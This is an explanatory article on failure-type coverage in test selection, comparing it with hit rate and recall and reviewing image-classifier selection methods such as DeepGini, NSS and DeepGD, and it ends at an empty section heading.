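# Failure-type coverage: measuring whether a selected test set represents every known kind of failure

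## What failure-type coverage measures and how it differs from hit rate

Failure-type coverage measures how well a test set represents the known ways a system fails. Testers sort failures into kinds, count the kinds that appear in the set, and divide by the number of kinds on a reference list. If a program that reads handwriting makes five kinds of mistake and a test set includes examples of four, coverage is 80%. Software testers, builders of image classifiers and researchers who probe language models for harmful behaviour use some version of it, often under another name.

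Failure-type coverage usually appears beside the hit rate, which is the share of tests in the set that make the system fail. The two sometimes rise and fall together, but a set can consist entirely of failing tests and still show only one or two types of failure.

### Why testers select, and what they select from

A test here is an input plus a way to judge the result, such as a photograph and its correct label, a request that a chatbot should refuse, or a software bug and the checks that a repair has to pass. The candidate pool is every test that someone could run, and the selected test set is the smaller group chosen from it to run.

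Developers select test inputs because labelling and running all of them can be expensive. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers gather unlabelled data easily but have to pay people to label it, and that labelling everything is unrealistic for medical data, which requires expert labellers. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) adds that running the tests is also expensive when the system operates inside a flight simulator or a self-driving car. For AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools, running the tests accounts for most of the cost. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks, at about $225, and developers want a new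 pass whenever they change the model, the prompt or the tools.

A failure type is a category of failures. Testers may group failures by symptom (the classifier reads a 7 as a 1), by the request that provoked the failure, or by a guess at the cause. People usually want to know the cause. The 1997 survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May) uses "fault" for a defect in the software and "failure" for a run that produces a wrong output. One fault can produce any number of failures, so a tester learns little more from seeing forty failures caused by the same fault than from seeing two.

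*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) draws the main argument for counting failure types from conventional software testing. Testers of conventional software try to find as many distinct faults as they can rather than maximise the failure rate, and the paper argues that neural networks give no reason to do otherwise. Aghababaeyan and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram of two equally large subsets of a pool. The model gets 70% of the inputs wrong in the first subset, but many of the mistakes are near-duplicates, while in the second it gets 40% wrong and the mistakes lie far apart. The paper calls the second subset more informative.

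The diagram is an illustration, not an experiment, and it assumes that inputs which look alike fail for the same reason. If they do, a high hit rate can come mostly from repeats of the same failure. But if similar inputs fail for different reasons, grouping them by similarity hides those differences. Any coverage figure has the same problem, because it depends on how someone sorted the failures into types.

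### The two formulas and an example

Write S for the selected set, |S| for the number of tests in it, and L for the reference list of failure types. Then:

hit rate = (failing tests in S) ÷ |S|

coverage = (distinct types on L that appear in S) ÷ (number of types on L)

The second formula resembles older measures of test adequacy, which Zhu and colleagues define in general as a number from 0 to 1 attached to a test set. Their examples are also fractions. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. The mutation score is the share of artificial faults planted in a program that the tests detect. Its denominator excludes planted changes that don't affect the program's behaviour, since no test could detect them. Failure-type coverage has the same problem with its denominator, as discussed below.

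Triggering the same failure type repeatedly does not raise coverage. *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026), a study of online applications built from many small services, gives a run the same score whether it triggers a failure type once or ten times, and defends this as the conservative choice. Plain coverage also ignores severity, and the paper acknowledges that a broken payment counts as much as a broken product lookup.

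In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 tests, the system fails 100, and these failures fall into five types with 60, 25, 10, 4 and 1 members. The budget allows 20 tests.

Suppose a selection method returns 20 failures, all from the two common types out of five known types. The hit rate is 20/20, or 100%, and coverage is 2/5, or 40%. Suppose a second method returns one failure of each type, five more failures, and ten tests that the system passes. The hit rate falls to 50% and coverage rises to 100%. Someone who wants to show quickly that the system can fail will prefer the first set, but someone who has to repair the system will probably prefer the second, even though the system passes half of its tests.

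The example shows that a high hit rate is no evidence of high failure-type coverage, or vice versa. The two measures do not necessarily conflict, since this pool contains a set of twenty failures that includes all five types and would score 100% on both.

### Where the list of types comes from

This section has not yet explained where the list of five failure types comes from. Researchers draw up such a list in one of three ways, and their choice of method can matter more than their choice of tests.

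Evaluators can list every conceivable failure type before running any tests. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) does this for classifiers with ten possible labels. It defines a failure type as a pair of labels, one correct and one wrong. Each of the ten labels can be mistaken for nine others, so the list has 10 × 9 = 90 entries. *WM-Cov* (2026), which concerns simulated driving, describes each scenario by six features, one of which is failure mode. It fixes a set of admissible categories for each feature and uses the size of that set as the denominator of the coverage score. A list of this kind takes no work to apply and is the same for everyone. But the system may never make some of the listed mistakes. A score of 100% may then be impossible for any test set, and a low score can simply mean that the system is good.

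Alternatively, researchers can run the full pool and list the failure types that occur. Aghababaeyan and colleagues do this, using the total number of faults that the entire dataset reveals as their denominator. Every type on such a list can be found by selecting tests from the pool. However, drawing up the list requires labelling and running the whole pool, which selection is meant to avoid, and they acknowledge that testers cannot know the total in advance. Coverage of a full-pool list is therefore mainly useful in research, for deciding which selection method to trust based on datasets that are already fully labelled.

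When programs can generate unlimited tests, researchers can't run them all to list every failure type, but they can combine the failures that several tools find. In *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026), a contest between test generators for an in-car assistant, the organisers pooled the failing inputs from all entrants, grouped similar ones into clusters, and scored each entrant by the share of clusters it reached. These clusters include only failures that at least one entrant found, so a failure type that they all missed doesn't lower any entrant's score.

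The same selected set can get three different scores, depending on which failure types are counted. Suppose the planners of the invented system listed ten conceivable types. Five of these occur in the pool, and three existing tools together found four of the five, missing the type that has only one failure.

| Reference list | Types on the list | All-failures set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every conceivable type | 10 | 2/10 = 20% | 5/10 = 50% |
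| Every type the full pool produced | 5 | 2/5 = 40% | 5/5 = 100% |
| Every type the three tools found | 4 | 2/4 = 50% | 4/4 = 100% |

In the bottom row, the mixed set contains a fifth type that is not on the list. The formula excludes it because the numerator counts only types on L; otherwise the score would be 125%. If the method behind the mixed set were later added to the three tools, the list would grow to five types and the all-failures set's score would fall from 50% to 40%, even though its tests had not changed. A coverage figure is therefore close to meaningless without its list, and figures based on different lists are not comparable.

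None of the three lists contains failure types that nobody has thought of or seen, though statisticians have ways to estimate how many remain.

### Measures that look like coverage

"Represented in the set" can mean two things. Targeted coverage is the share of failure types that testers wrote or chose at least one test to probe. Triggered coverage is the share that at least one test produces in the system. If we replace the mixed set's only example of the rarest type with a test written to provoke that type, and the system passes it, targeted coverage stays at 100% but triggered coverage drops to 80%.

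Targeted coverage depends only on the tests, so anyone can compute it before running them. Triggered coverage also depends on the system. If developers fix two types of failure and rerun the same tests, triggered coverage of a fixed list falls because the system improved, not because the tests got worse. Triggered coverage also depends on the judge, which decides what counts as a failure. *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* measures triggered coverage and counts a response as a failure only if the server reports an internal error. This misses wrong answers marked as successful, so the applications may have more failure types than the 9 and 14 it reports.

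Failure recall is the share of individual failures, rather than failure types, that the set contains. The all-failures set has a recall of 20% (20 of the 100) and the mixed set 10%, although the mixed set has higher coverage. Recall and coverage are confused mostly because of how they are named. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, study which photographs are worth capturing again from a screen or a print to see whether a classifier still recognises them. Testing the riskiest 20% finds 67% of the failures under mild screen recapture and 45% under mild print recapture. They call this share "failure coverage" but state clearly that it is recall. Their figures don't show whether the failures found are of many kinds or of one.

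"Fault detection rate" is a worse trap, because two groups use it for opposite things. For Huang and colleagues it is the hit rate: when their method selects 5% of a pool of handwritten digits, the classifier gets 81.8% of the selected images wrong. For Aghababaeyan and colleagues it is a relative of coverage:

fault detection rate = (distinct faults found by S) ÷ min(|S|, total faults in the pool)

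The minimum adjusts the score for small test budgets. If each test can reveal at most one fault, three tests cannot reveal four, so the formula divides by three. In one of the paper's examples, a set of three inputs contains two mispredictions with a common cause, which count as one fault. The set scores 1/3 (33%), where plain coverage would be 1/4. Once a set has at least as many tests as there are faults, the result is plain coverage.

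Balance is a separate matter again. A type counts as covered whether it supplies one test or nineteen. The usual index of evenness comes from ecology, and Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought it into software testing as part of a larger analogy in which each test input is an animal and each kind of behaviour a species. With qᵢ for the share of type i and k for the number of types, the index is

J = −(Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ) ÷ ln k

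Evenness equals 1 when all types are equally common and approaches 0 when nearly all failures belong to one type. In Böhme's example with two types, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.47. In the invented pool, two sets of 20 failures can both contain all five types but differ in evenness. A set with 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1 failures per type scores 0.48, while one with 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1 scores 0.94. Both sets have a perfect hit rate and perfect coverage. The difference matters when reporting a failure rate for each type, because one test is very weak evidence for a rate.

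### What random drawing would achieve

Whether 40% coverage is poor depends on how much coverage random selection would achieve. Böhme models testing as repeated sampling, where each draw has a fixed probability pᵢ of belonging to type i. Expected coverage follows from this model in three steps.

A single draw misses type i with probability 1 − pᵢ. If draws are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so at least one example turns up with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Expected coverage is the average of this quantity over all k types:

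expected coverage = (1/k) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Averaging is valid even though the failure types share a limited number of places in the test set, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the parts are independent.

For 20 draws from the 100 failures, putting each failure back after drawing it, the numbers are these:

| Failures of the type, out of 100 | Chance of at least one in 20 draws |
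|---|---|
| 60 | over 99.9% |
| 25 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 87.8% |
| 4 | 55.8% |
| 1 | 18.2% |
| Mean over the five types | 72.3% |

Drawing 20 failing tests at random, without regard to type, would give an expected coverage of about 72%. The all-failures set had only 40% coverage, presumably because its selection method relied on some feature of the two common types to spot failures.

On average, the sample misses 1.38 of the five types, and the two rarest types account for 91% of that shortfall, though they hold only 5% of the failures. A type's chance of being missed depends on npᵢ, the expected number of times it appears in the sample. For the rarest type, this is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. Even 100 draws give only a 63% chance of including that type, and a 95% chance takes about 300. Yet the coverage formula gives this type a weight of one fifth, the same as the type with 60 failures.

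A real test set does not contain the same test twice. For drawing without replacement, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, use an exact expression. If K of the N tests in a pool expose a fault, then n tests drawn at random catch it with probability

1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Applied to the 100 failures this raises the expected coverage slightly, from 72% to 74%.

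A study of 231 real faults from open-source programs, each with a pool of existing tests, suggests that very rare failure types are common. For about 30% of the faults, only one test in the pool exposed the fault. The chance of catching such a fault with randomly chosen tests equals the fraction of the pool that is run, so a random tenth of the pool catches it 10% of the time. If 23 tests out of 6,068 expose a fault, which is under 0.4% of the pool, a random tenth catches it 91% of the time.

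Drawing at random from all 1,000 tests in the invented pool, including passes, gives an expected hit rate of 10% and expected coverage of about 28%. Drawing at random from only the failures raises expected coverage to 72%. Targeting failures therefore improves coverage a great deal, until the method starts returning the same failure repeatedly. A tester who also knows each test's type can do better still with greedy selection, which picks the test that adds the most coverage at each step.

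One could object that failure-type coverage gives too much weight to rare types. Böhme distinguishes species coverage, which corresponds to failure-type coverage, from sample coverage, which is the share of individuals whose species appear in the sample. Sample coverage therefore weights each type by how common it is. On that measure, 20 random failures from the invented pool score about 96% on average, and even the all-failures set scores 85%. The 96% figure is more relevant if the concern is how often users will meet a problem that the tests missed, but it offers little reassurance if one occurrence of the rare type could be a disaster.

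### Why sets must be the same size

Chen and colleagues note that adding a test to a set cannot lower the number of faults the set detects. Nor can it lower failure-type coverage, provided the list of types is fixed. Drawing at random from the 100 failures gives an expected coverage of 48% with 5 draws, 61% with 10, 72% with 20, 85% with 50 and 92% with 100. A method that reaches 85% with 50 failing tests has therefore done no better than chance, while one that reaches 80% with 20 has. Ranking the two by coverage alone would wrongly put the first method ahead.

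Coverage also grows more slowly as testing continues. In one week-long run that Böhme describes, a program that generates random inputs for an image library had found an estimated 78% of the reachable execution paths after 12 hours and about 98% after a day. The remaining six days added roughly two percentage points.

Unlike coverage, hit rate can fall as a test set grows. It must eventually fall because the pool contains a limited number of failures. If the pool has 100 failures, for example, a set of 200 cannot have a hit rate above 50%. Enlarging a set can therefore raise its coverage while lowering its hit rate, even if the selection method stays the same.

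Comparing sets of equal size solves most of this problem, but some ways of doing it are flawed. Chen and colleagues criticise the common practice of drawing thousands of random sets of one fixed size and correlating an adequacy score with fault detection. Nearly every such set catches a common fault and very few catch a rare one, so detection varies little between sets and the correlations are small even where the underlying relationship is strong. They recommend building sets with each selection method and comparing each set with a baseline of the same size. In their own comparison, sets chosen to execute more of the code detected more faults than random sets of the same size.

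Test sets of the same size can cost different amounts to run. Asgari and colleagues used two methods to choose 100 tasks from the agent benchmark SWE-bench Verified. One set cost $47 to run and the other $80, because the second method favoured hard tasks, which take longer. Comparing methods at equal spending could therefore give rather different results from comparing them at equal size.

### Estimating the overall success rate

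A third purpose of selecting tests is to estimate how well the system would do on the whole pool without running every test. This requires a set that resembles the pool, including tests the system passes. Neither hit rate nor coverage measures that resemblance.

Asgari and colleagues compared this purpose with failure-finding on ten agent benchmarks, using fourteen task-selection methods and a baseline that drew on other agents' past results. None of the fourteen methods uses any agent's results. Some select a range of task types, while others predict which tasks are hard, in several cases by asking a separate language model. The variant that found the most failures on SWE-bench Verified has that model grade each task from 1 to 4 on several aspects of difficulty, such as how hard the bug is to locate and how large the repair is likely to be. It then adds up the standardised grades and selects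 the hardest tasks first.

When selecting 100 of 500 tasks, this variant found a median of 53.0 failures across 13 agents, compared with 27.4 for random selection. But it was the worst method on that benchmark for estimating the agents' overall success rate. Its median error was 25.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for random selection and 1.8 for Category Partition. Category Partition groups tasks by features such as software project and text length, then takes one task from each group in turn.

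A selected set's estimate of the success rate is 1 minus its hit rate, and the true success rate is 1 minus the pool's failure rate, so the error is the gap between the hit rate and the pool's failure rate. For example, the agent GPT 5.2 Codex fails 136 of the 500 tasks, or 27.2%, so a selected set with a hit rate of 53% underestimates its success rate by 25.8 points. The more a method concentrates failures in the selected set, the larger this error becomes, unless someone corrects the estimate afterwards.

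In the invented pool, the true failure rate is 10%, but estimating it from the all-failures set gives 100%, and from the mixed set 50%. The mixed set's estimate is still wrong despite full coverage of failure types, because the set achieves that coverage by deliberately over-representing the rare types.

The 53 failures for GPT 5.2 Codex amount to a recall of about 39%. The study does not sort failures into types, so these could reflect dozens of separate weaknesses or a handful. A good spread of tasks does not show how many types are covered either. Category Partition divides SWE-bench Verified into 89 groups of tasks before any agent has run, and an agent may fail in the same way in twenty of them.

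## Image classifiers: label pairs and clusters as failure types

An image classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list, so every mistake involves two labels, the right one and the wrong one. That makes kinds of mistake easy to count, but researchers only began counting them in the early 2020s. For several years before that, they counted the total number of mistakes or tracked which parts of a network the tests had exercised.

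### From neuron coverage to label pairs

A neural network passes an image through layers of small computing units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. In 2017 Pei and colleagues built a testing tool, DeepXplore, on the idea that testers should prefer test sets that cover more neurons, where a test covers a neuron if it pushes the neuron's output above a threshold. They modeled this measure, neuron coverage, on statement coverage in ordinary software, where tests cannot expose a fault in a line of code they never run. Other researchers refined the measure, for instance by dividing each neuron's range of outputs into 1,000 bands and counting the bands that the tests reach.

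*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* gives two reasons why the analogy between code coverage and neuron coverage is weak. Testers of conventional software can usually assume that inputs which run the same code will pass or fail together, but programmers don't write a network's logic into its neurons as they write it in code. A few images can also be enough to reach high neuron coverage, so a high score means little.

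That study drew test sets at random and checked whether those with higher neuron coverage also exposed more distinct faults, counted by a method described below. It tested seven versions of neuron coverage on six combinations of dataset and network, with five set sizes each. Of these 210 comparisons, 18 showed a positive and statistically significant correlation, while chance alone would produce about five. Earlier studies had found more encouraging results, but mostly with adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to fool a network.

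Huang and colleagues found that neuron coverage does little to raise the hit rate either. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, one network misclassified 16.2% of the images selected by the 1,000-band version and 16.0% of those selected at random. The method did better in some cases. With a small network on handwritten digits, the rates were 42.2% and 21.3%, so neuron coverage and hit rate do seem to be weakly linked.

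Uncertainty proved a much better guide to mistakes. A classifier outputs a probability for each label, and DeepGini, which Feng and colleagues published in 2020, scores an image by how widely the network spreads those probabilities. With pᵢ for the probability of label i, the score is

Gini score = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

If the network puts all its probability on one label, the score is 0. A 90–10 split between two labels scores 0.18, an even split between two scores 0.5, and an even split among ten scores 0.9. A tester runs the network on the unlabelled pool and pays people to label only the images with the highest scores.

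DeepGini is designed to raise the hit rate, regardless of whether the mistakes resemble one another. In *Adaptive Test Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2022) provided a way to compare mistakes by defining the fault type of a misclassified image as the pair (true label → predicted label). A 7 read as a 1 is one type and a 1 read as a 7 is another, so ten labels give the 90 types mentioned earlier.

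Their selection method, usually called ATS, cannot use these pairs directly because nobody knows the true labels until after selection, so it uses the network's output probabilities instead. ATS builds the set step by step, preferring uncertain images whose pattern of probabilities differs from those already in the set. Gao and colleagues reported that it beat several kinds of neuron coverage at finding mistakes and at supplying useful images for retraining.

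### A coverage rate for label pairs

A network may not make all 90 mistakes. Huang and colleagues therefore divided by the number of types that actually occur, and called the result the Fault Type Coverage Rate:

FTCR = (label pairs among the selected set's mistakes) ÷ (label pairs among the whole pool's mistakes)

This is triggered coverage of a full-pool list, so it needs the true label of every image in the pool. Huang and colleagues had these labels because they made the pool by altering the standard test images of four datasets, and each altered image kept its original label. They gave each image one alteration, chosen at random from shifting, rotating, rescaling, shearing, blurring, and changing the contrast or brightness.

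Huang and colleagues used four datasets with ten labels each: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and SVHN. They tested two networks on each dataset, giving eight pairs of dataset and network. The networks used four common designs, LeNet-1, LeNet-5, ResNet-20 and VGG-16. The experiment compared seven selection methods with random selection. Three were forms of neuron coverage, and the others included DeepGini, ATS and the team's own method, NSS.

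NSS (neuron sensitivity guided selection) slightly alters each candidate image, for example with a small rotation, and measures how much the outputs of the network's most sensitive neurons change. It selects the images with the largest total change, on the theory that a network is likely to misclassify an image if a harmless alteration affects its neurons that much. Like DeepGini, it needs no labels, but unlike DeepGini, it needs access to the network's internals.

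The researchers measured the hit rate with 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the pool selected. For coverage, they plotted FTCR as the selected share rose from 1% to 20% and reported the area under each curve as a percentage. They do not say what area counts as 100%, but this probably makes little difference. One per cent of a 10,000-image pool is 100 images, enough for an ideal selection to include all 90 pairs, so an ideal curve would show full coverage throughout. The area score is therefore roughly the average coverage over the range. Methods that find many types early score higher, and a method that finds few early can score poorly even if it catches up by the end.

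### When more mistakes meant fewer types

The hit rates below are for 5% of the pool, and the areas cover 1% to 20%. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and network | Hit rate, random | Hit rate, DeepGini | Hit rate, NSS | Area, random | Area, DeepGini | Area, NSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 21.3 | 61.8 | 81.8 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 18.8 | 58.2 | 81.8 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 91.6 |
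| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-1 | 31.2 | 57.8 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 26.3 | 55.0 | 89.4 | 71.6 | 62.3 | 72.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 30.9 | 60.2 | 68.6 | 74.2 | 62.2 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 28.8 | 50.4 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 52.7 | 90.0 | 91.5 | 98.2 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 16.0 | 53.0 | 77.3 | 74.6 | 88.5 | 89.1 |

DeepGini found more mistakes and more types of mistake than random selection in six of the eight pairs. The exceptions are Fashion-MNIST with ResNet-20 and CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, where DeepGini's hit rate was about twice that of random selection but its area under the coverage curve was clearly smaller.

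For Fashion-MNIST, 5% of the pool is 500 images, so DeepGini's selection contained 275 mistakes and a random selection about 130. With 20% selected, the figures were about 850 and 520. DeepGini's average coverage was still nine points lower than random selection's, so its mistakes must have been heavily concentrated in some label pairs. If they had been a random sample of all the network's mistakes, their larger number would have given DeepGini higher expected coverage.

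Neuron coverage did even worse. Two of its three forms had a smaller area than random selection in all eight pairs, and the third, the 1,000-band version, did in six. Choosing images to activate as many neurons as possible would usually have revealed fewer kinds of mistake than choosing them at random.

ATS, which Gao and colleagues designed for variety, did worse than random selection in three pairs. One of these results looks doubtful. On Fashion-MNIST with ResNet-20, the paper gives ATS and DeepGini the same area, 62.28, although their hit rates at 5% were 40.3% and 55.0%, so one of the two areas may be a copying error. The CIFAR-10 example does not have this problem. Its areas are 62.23 for DeepGini, 63.48 for ATS and 74.15 for random selection. Huang and colleagues also state in their text that DeepGini did worse than random selection in both cases.

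NSS beat random selection on both measures in every pair, so a method can find more mistakes without giving up variety. Its lead in coverage varied widely, though. It was 26 points on MNIST with LeNet-5 but half a point on Fashion-MNIST with ResNet-20, even though NSS found more than three times as many mistakes there as random selection in the first 5% of the pool. Half a point could easily be noise. The NSS curve also stays above all the others only once the selection exceeds about 13% of the pool, so a tester selecting fewer inputs might sometimes do better with another method.

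A second paper from the same group, *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2023), reports similar success on both counts for a method based on groups of neurons instead of single ones.

### Why uncertain images repeat the same mistakes

Huang and colleagues partly explain this by noting that DeepGini finds only the mistakes that a network makes with low confidence. If the network calls an ankle boot a sneaker with 99% probability, the image gets a score near zero and ranks near the bottom of the list. Some label pairs may consist mostly of confident mistakes. DeepGini will reach those pairs late or never, while random selection is as likely to pick their images as any others.

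The scoring formula probably adds to the problem. An image can score above 0.5 only if the network spreads its probability over more than two labels, so images at the top of the list tend to resemble several categories at once. In Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts look alike. Mistakes confined to those five labels can produce at most 5 × 4 = 20 of the 90 pairs, however many a tester collects. Huang and colleagues don't report which pairs DeepGini missed, so this explanation is likely but not established.

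DeepGini scores each image separately and keeps no record of what it has already picked. This can't fully explain its poor coverage, because ATS keeps such a record and still fell below random on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16. Two images can have quite different patterns of probabilities and still belong to the same label pair.

The dataset alone does not determine whether DeepGini beats random selection. On the same clothing images, DeepGini won by 13 points of area with LeNet-1 and lost by 9 with ResNet-20. On CIFAR-10, it also lost with one network but not with the other. A tester who has not yet labelled the pool has no simple way to know which method will do better.

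### Variety without many mistakes

*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (Rahman and Eisty, September 2025) shows the opposite pattern. Its method is meant for networks that output only a label, without probabilities. It trains a small imitation of the network, makes many slightly damaged copies of the imitation, and selects the images whose label changes in many of the copies. Rahman and Eisty tried it on adversarial images made from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using two networks, two attack methods and three ways of damaging the copies, for a total of 24 settings.

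The method had the highest fault detection rate in 12 of the 24 settings. Rahman and Eisty rank it third for variety of label pairs, behind KDE and DSA, two methods that select the images that differ most from the network's training data. But KDE and DSA were the worst at detecting faults, and on average did worse than random selection. In one setting with ResNet-20 on MNIST, KDE scored 0.18 for fault detection and 0.95 for variety, while the new method scored 0.95 for fault detection and 0.39 for variety.

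Third place overstates how well the new method did. The ranking matches the number of settings in which each method selected the widest variety of mistakes (nine each for KDE and DSA, five for the new method), but DeepGini selected a wider variety than the new method in 17 of the 24 settings.

The figures need some caution. The variety score is a ratio to a theoretical maximum, yet six of the published values exceed 1. Random selection scored at least 0.77 for fault detection in every setting, although the networks misclassified only 25% to 42% of the attacked images. Under the paper's formula, random selection could do that well only if the selected sets included most of the pool.

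DSA's success also conflicts with the earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which DSA covered fewer label pairs than random selection in seven of eight cases. Both studies count label pairs, but one used images with everyday changes and the other used adversarial images. A method's rank for variety on one kind of pool is apparently a poor guide to its rank on another.

### Clusters of similar mistakes

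A label pair records a symptom and not a cause. A network might read a 7 as a 1 because the writer left out the crossbar, because the digit leans, or because the image is blurred, and FTCR counts all three as one type. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* tries to get closer to causes by grouping misclassified images that look alike and counting each group as one fault. The researchers do this in five steps:

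1. They run the trained network on both its training images and its test images and keep every image it gets wrong. With LeNet-5 on MNIST, this gave 8,055 training images and 1,215 test images.
2. They pass these images through a copy of VGG-16 trained on millions of photographs. Here VGG-16 is not the network under test but a tool for describing images, and it turns each one into 512 numbers that record features such as shapes and colours. The researchers add two more numbers, for the true label and the predicted label.
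3. Grouping works badly with 514 numbers per image, so they use a program called UMAP to compress the description while keeping similar images close together.
4. A second program, HDBSCAN, looks for crowded regions and treats each one as a cluster. The researchers discard images in sparse regions as noise.
5. They repeat the procedure with more than 500 combinations of settings for each dataset and network. They keep the one whose clusters are tightest and best separated, judging by two standard scores and by inspecting the features of the images in each cluster.

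The result was between 85 and 187 clusters per network, after discarding 3% to 9% of the misclassified test images.

If all the images in a cluster fail for the same reason, training the network on some of them should fix the rest. To test this, the researchers took the ten largest clusters for each of two CIFAR-10 networks. They retrained the network on its original training data plus 85% of one cluster, tested it on the remaining 15%, and repeated this five times per cluster. The original networks scored zero on these images by definition. After retraining, average accuracy on the held-out images was 67% for one network and 69% for the other, compared with 28% and 30% on images from other clusters.

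That gap is good evidence that the clusters are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they track causes better than label pairs do. The clustering program receives both labels, so images in the same cluster will often share a label pair. Retraining on cats that the network called dogs would presumably help with other cats called dogs, whether or not the pictures looked alike. A better test would have compared each cluster with an equally large group drawn from a single label pair.

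The check also covers only the largest clusters, because most of the smaller ones hold too few images for this test. Yet the rare types best distinguish a good selection from a poor one, since random drawing tends to miss them. The researchers describe the validation as indirect.

### Selecting for variety with DeepGD

With faults defined as clusters, the same researchers asked whether more varied test sets expose more of them. They measured variety by geometric diversity. Each image is a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow, and the measure is the squared volume of the shape that the arrows span:

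geometric diversity = det(V × Vᵀ)

where each row of V describes one image. Two nearly identical images give arrows that almost coincide and span almost nothing, and two exact duplicates reduce the volume of the whole set to zero.

The researchers drew 60 random sets at each of five sizes for each of six combinations of dataset and network. In all 30 cases, geometric diversity correlated positively and significantly with the number of clusters found, while the best form of neuron coverage did so in only 5. The correlations for geometric diversity were modest, between 0.26 and 0.37 for LeNet-5 on MNIST. More diverse sets tended to reveal more kinds of mistake, but preliminary experiments had found no significant correlation between diversity and the hit rate.

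Some of this agreement may be built in, since the diversity measure and the clusters both use features that VGG-16 extracts from the images. To test one version of this worry, the researchers clustered all the test images, including those the network classified correctly, and checked whether sets that touched more of these clusters also found more faults. They found no positive correlation. This is reassuring, but neuron coverage still lacked the possible advantage of sharing features with the failure clusters.

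Aghababaeyan and colleagues then built DeepGD, which searches for test sets that balance a high average Gini score with high geometric diversity. There are too many possible sets to try them all, so DeepGD uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with 700 random sets and combines the most uncertain images from one set with the most uncertain from another. It then replaces a few images that are neither very uncertain nor very distinctive, keeps the sets that do best on the two objectives, and repeats the cycle 300 times.

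DeepGD equalled or beat every method it was compared with in all 18 settings, which covered six combinations of dataset and network and selections of 100, 300 or 500 images. Its lead was small. With 100 images, it averaged two percentage points over the next best method that needs no access to the network's interior, and never exceeded four. DeepGD took 200 to 850 seconds to run, while DeepGini took about five, but labelling the images costs far more than running either method.

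The gap between DeepGD and DeepGini was sometimes much wider. On MNIST with LeNet-1 and 100 images, DeepGD scored 42%, DeepGini 28% and random selection 12%. But MaxP, which subtracts the highest probability from 1, scored 41%. In that case, a small change in the uncertainty formula closed nearly all of the gap without measuring variety.

These scores use the adjusted fault detection rate described earlier, which divides by the size of the set when the set is smaller than the number of faults. As a result, the score can fall even when a larger set covers more faults. For one CIFAR-10 network with 187 clusters, DeepGD's score fell from 59% to 57% as the set grew from 100 images to 300, although the number of clusters it found rose from 59 to about 107.

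DeepGini beat random selection in all 18 settings, so the reversal that Huang and colleagues observed does not appear here. The two results don't contradict each other, because the DeepGD experiments included neither of the two combinations that showed the reversal. They also used unaltered images, smaller sets and a different definition of a failure type, any of which could have affected the result.

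Retraining gives some evidence that does not depend on how failure types are defined. Aghababaeyan and colleagues added 300 selected images to the training data and tested the retrained networks on new, altered versions of the test images. DeepGD's images produced on average 38% of the improvement available from training on all the altered images, compared with 32% for ATS, 31% for MaxP and 30% for DeepGini. Selecting images for both uncertainty and variety was more useful for repair than selecting for uncertainty alone.

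### Label pairs or clusters

Label pairs are easy to understand and require no settings, so anyone with the same images, labels and predictions will get the same count. But they are coarse. In Huang and colleagues' pool, a digit misread after rotation and one misread after blurring count as the same type if they have the same label pair, although the repairs might differ. Label pairs also scale poorly to longer lists of labels. A classifier with 1,000 labels has 999,000 possible pairs, and most test sets would contain only a tiny fraction of them.

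Clustering can split failures that share a label pair by how the images look. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found more clusters than the 90 possible label pairs in five of the six combinations of dataset and model they studied, and 85 clusters in the sixth, MNIST with LeNet-5. The number of clusters depends on the program that describes the images, the clustering program and its settings, so a team that made different choices would get a different list of failure types and a different coverage figure for the same test set.

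The discarded images are a more serious problem. A mistake that resembles no other forms no cluster, so it is left off the reference list and a test set gets no credit for finding it. Aghababaeyan and colleagues accept this because they consider frequent faults more important in practice. That seems right when the goal is to reduce the number of errors users meet, but it leaves out the errors that matter to a tester looking for rare but dangerous ones.

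Reporting coverage of both label pairs and clusters would be a sensible compromise. Both counts need the true labels of the whole pool, so a researcher who has computed one can add the other with little extra work. If a method covered the most failure types on both counts, its lead would be less likely to depend on how failure types were defined. Huang and colleagues report only label pairs, and the DeepGD experiments use only clusters, so it is hard to tell how far their findings agree.

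### What comparisons in 2026 count

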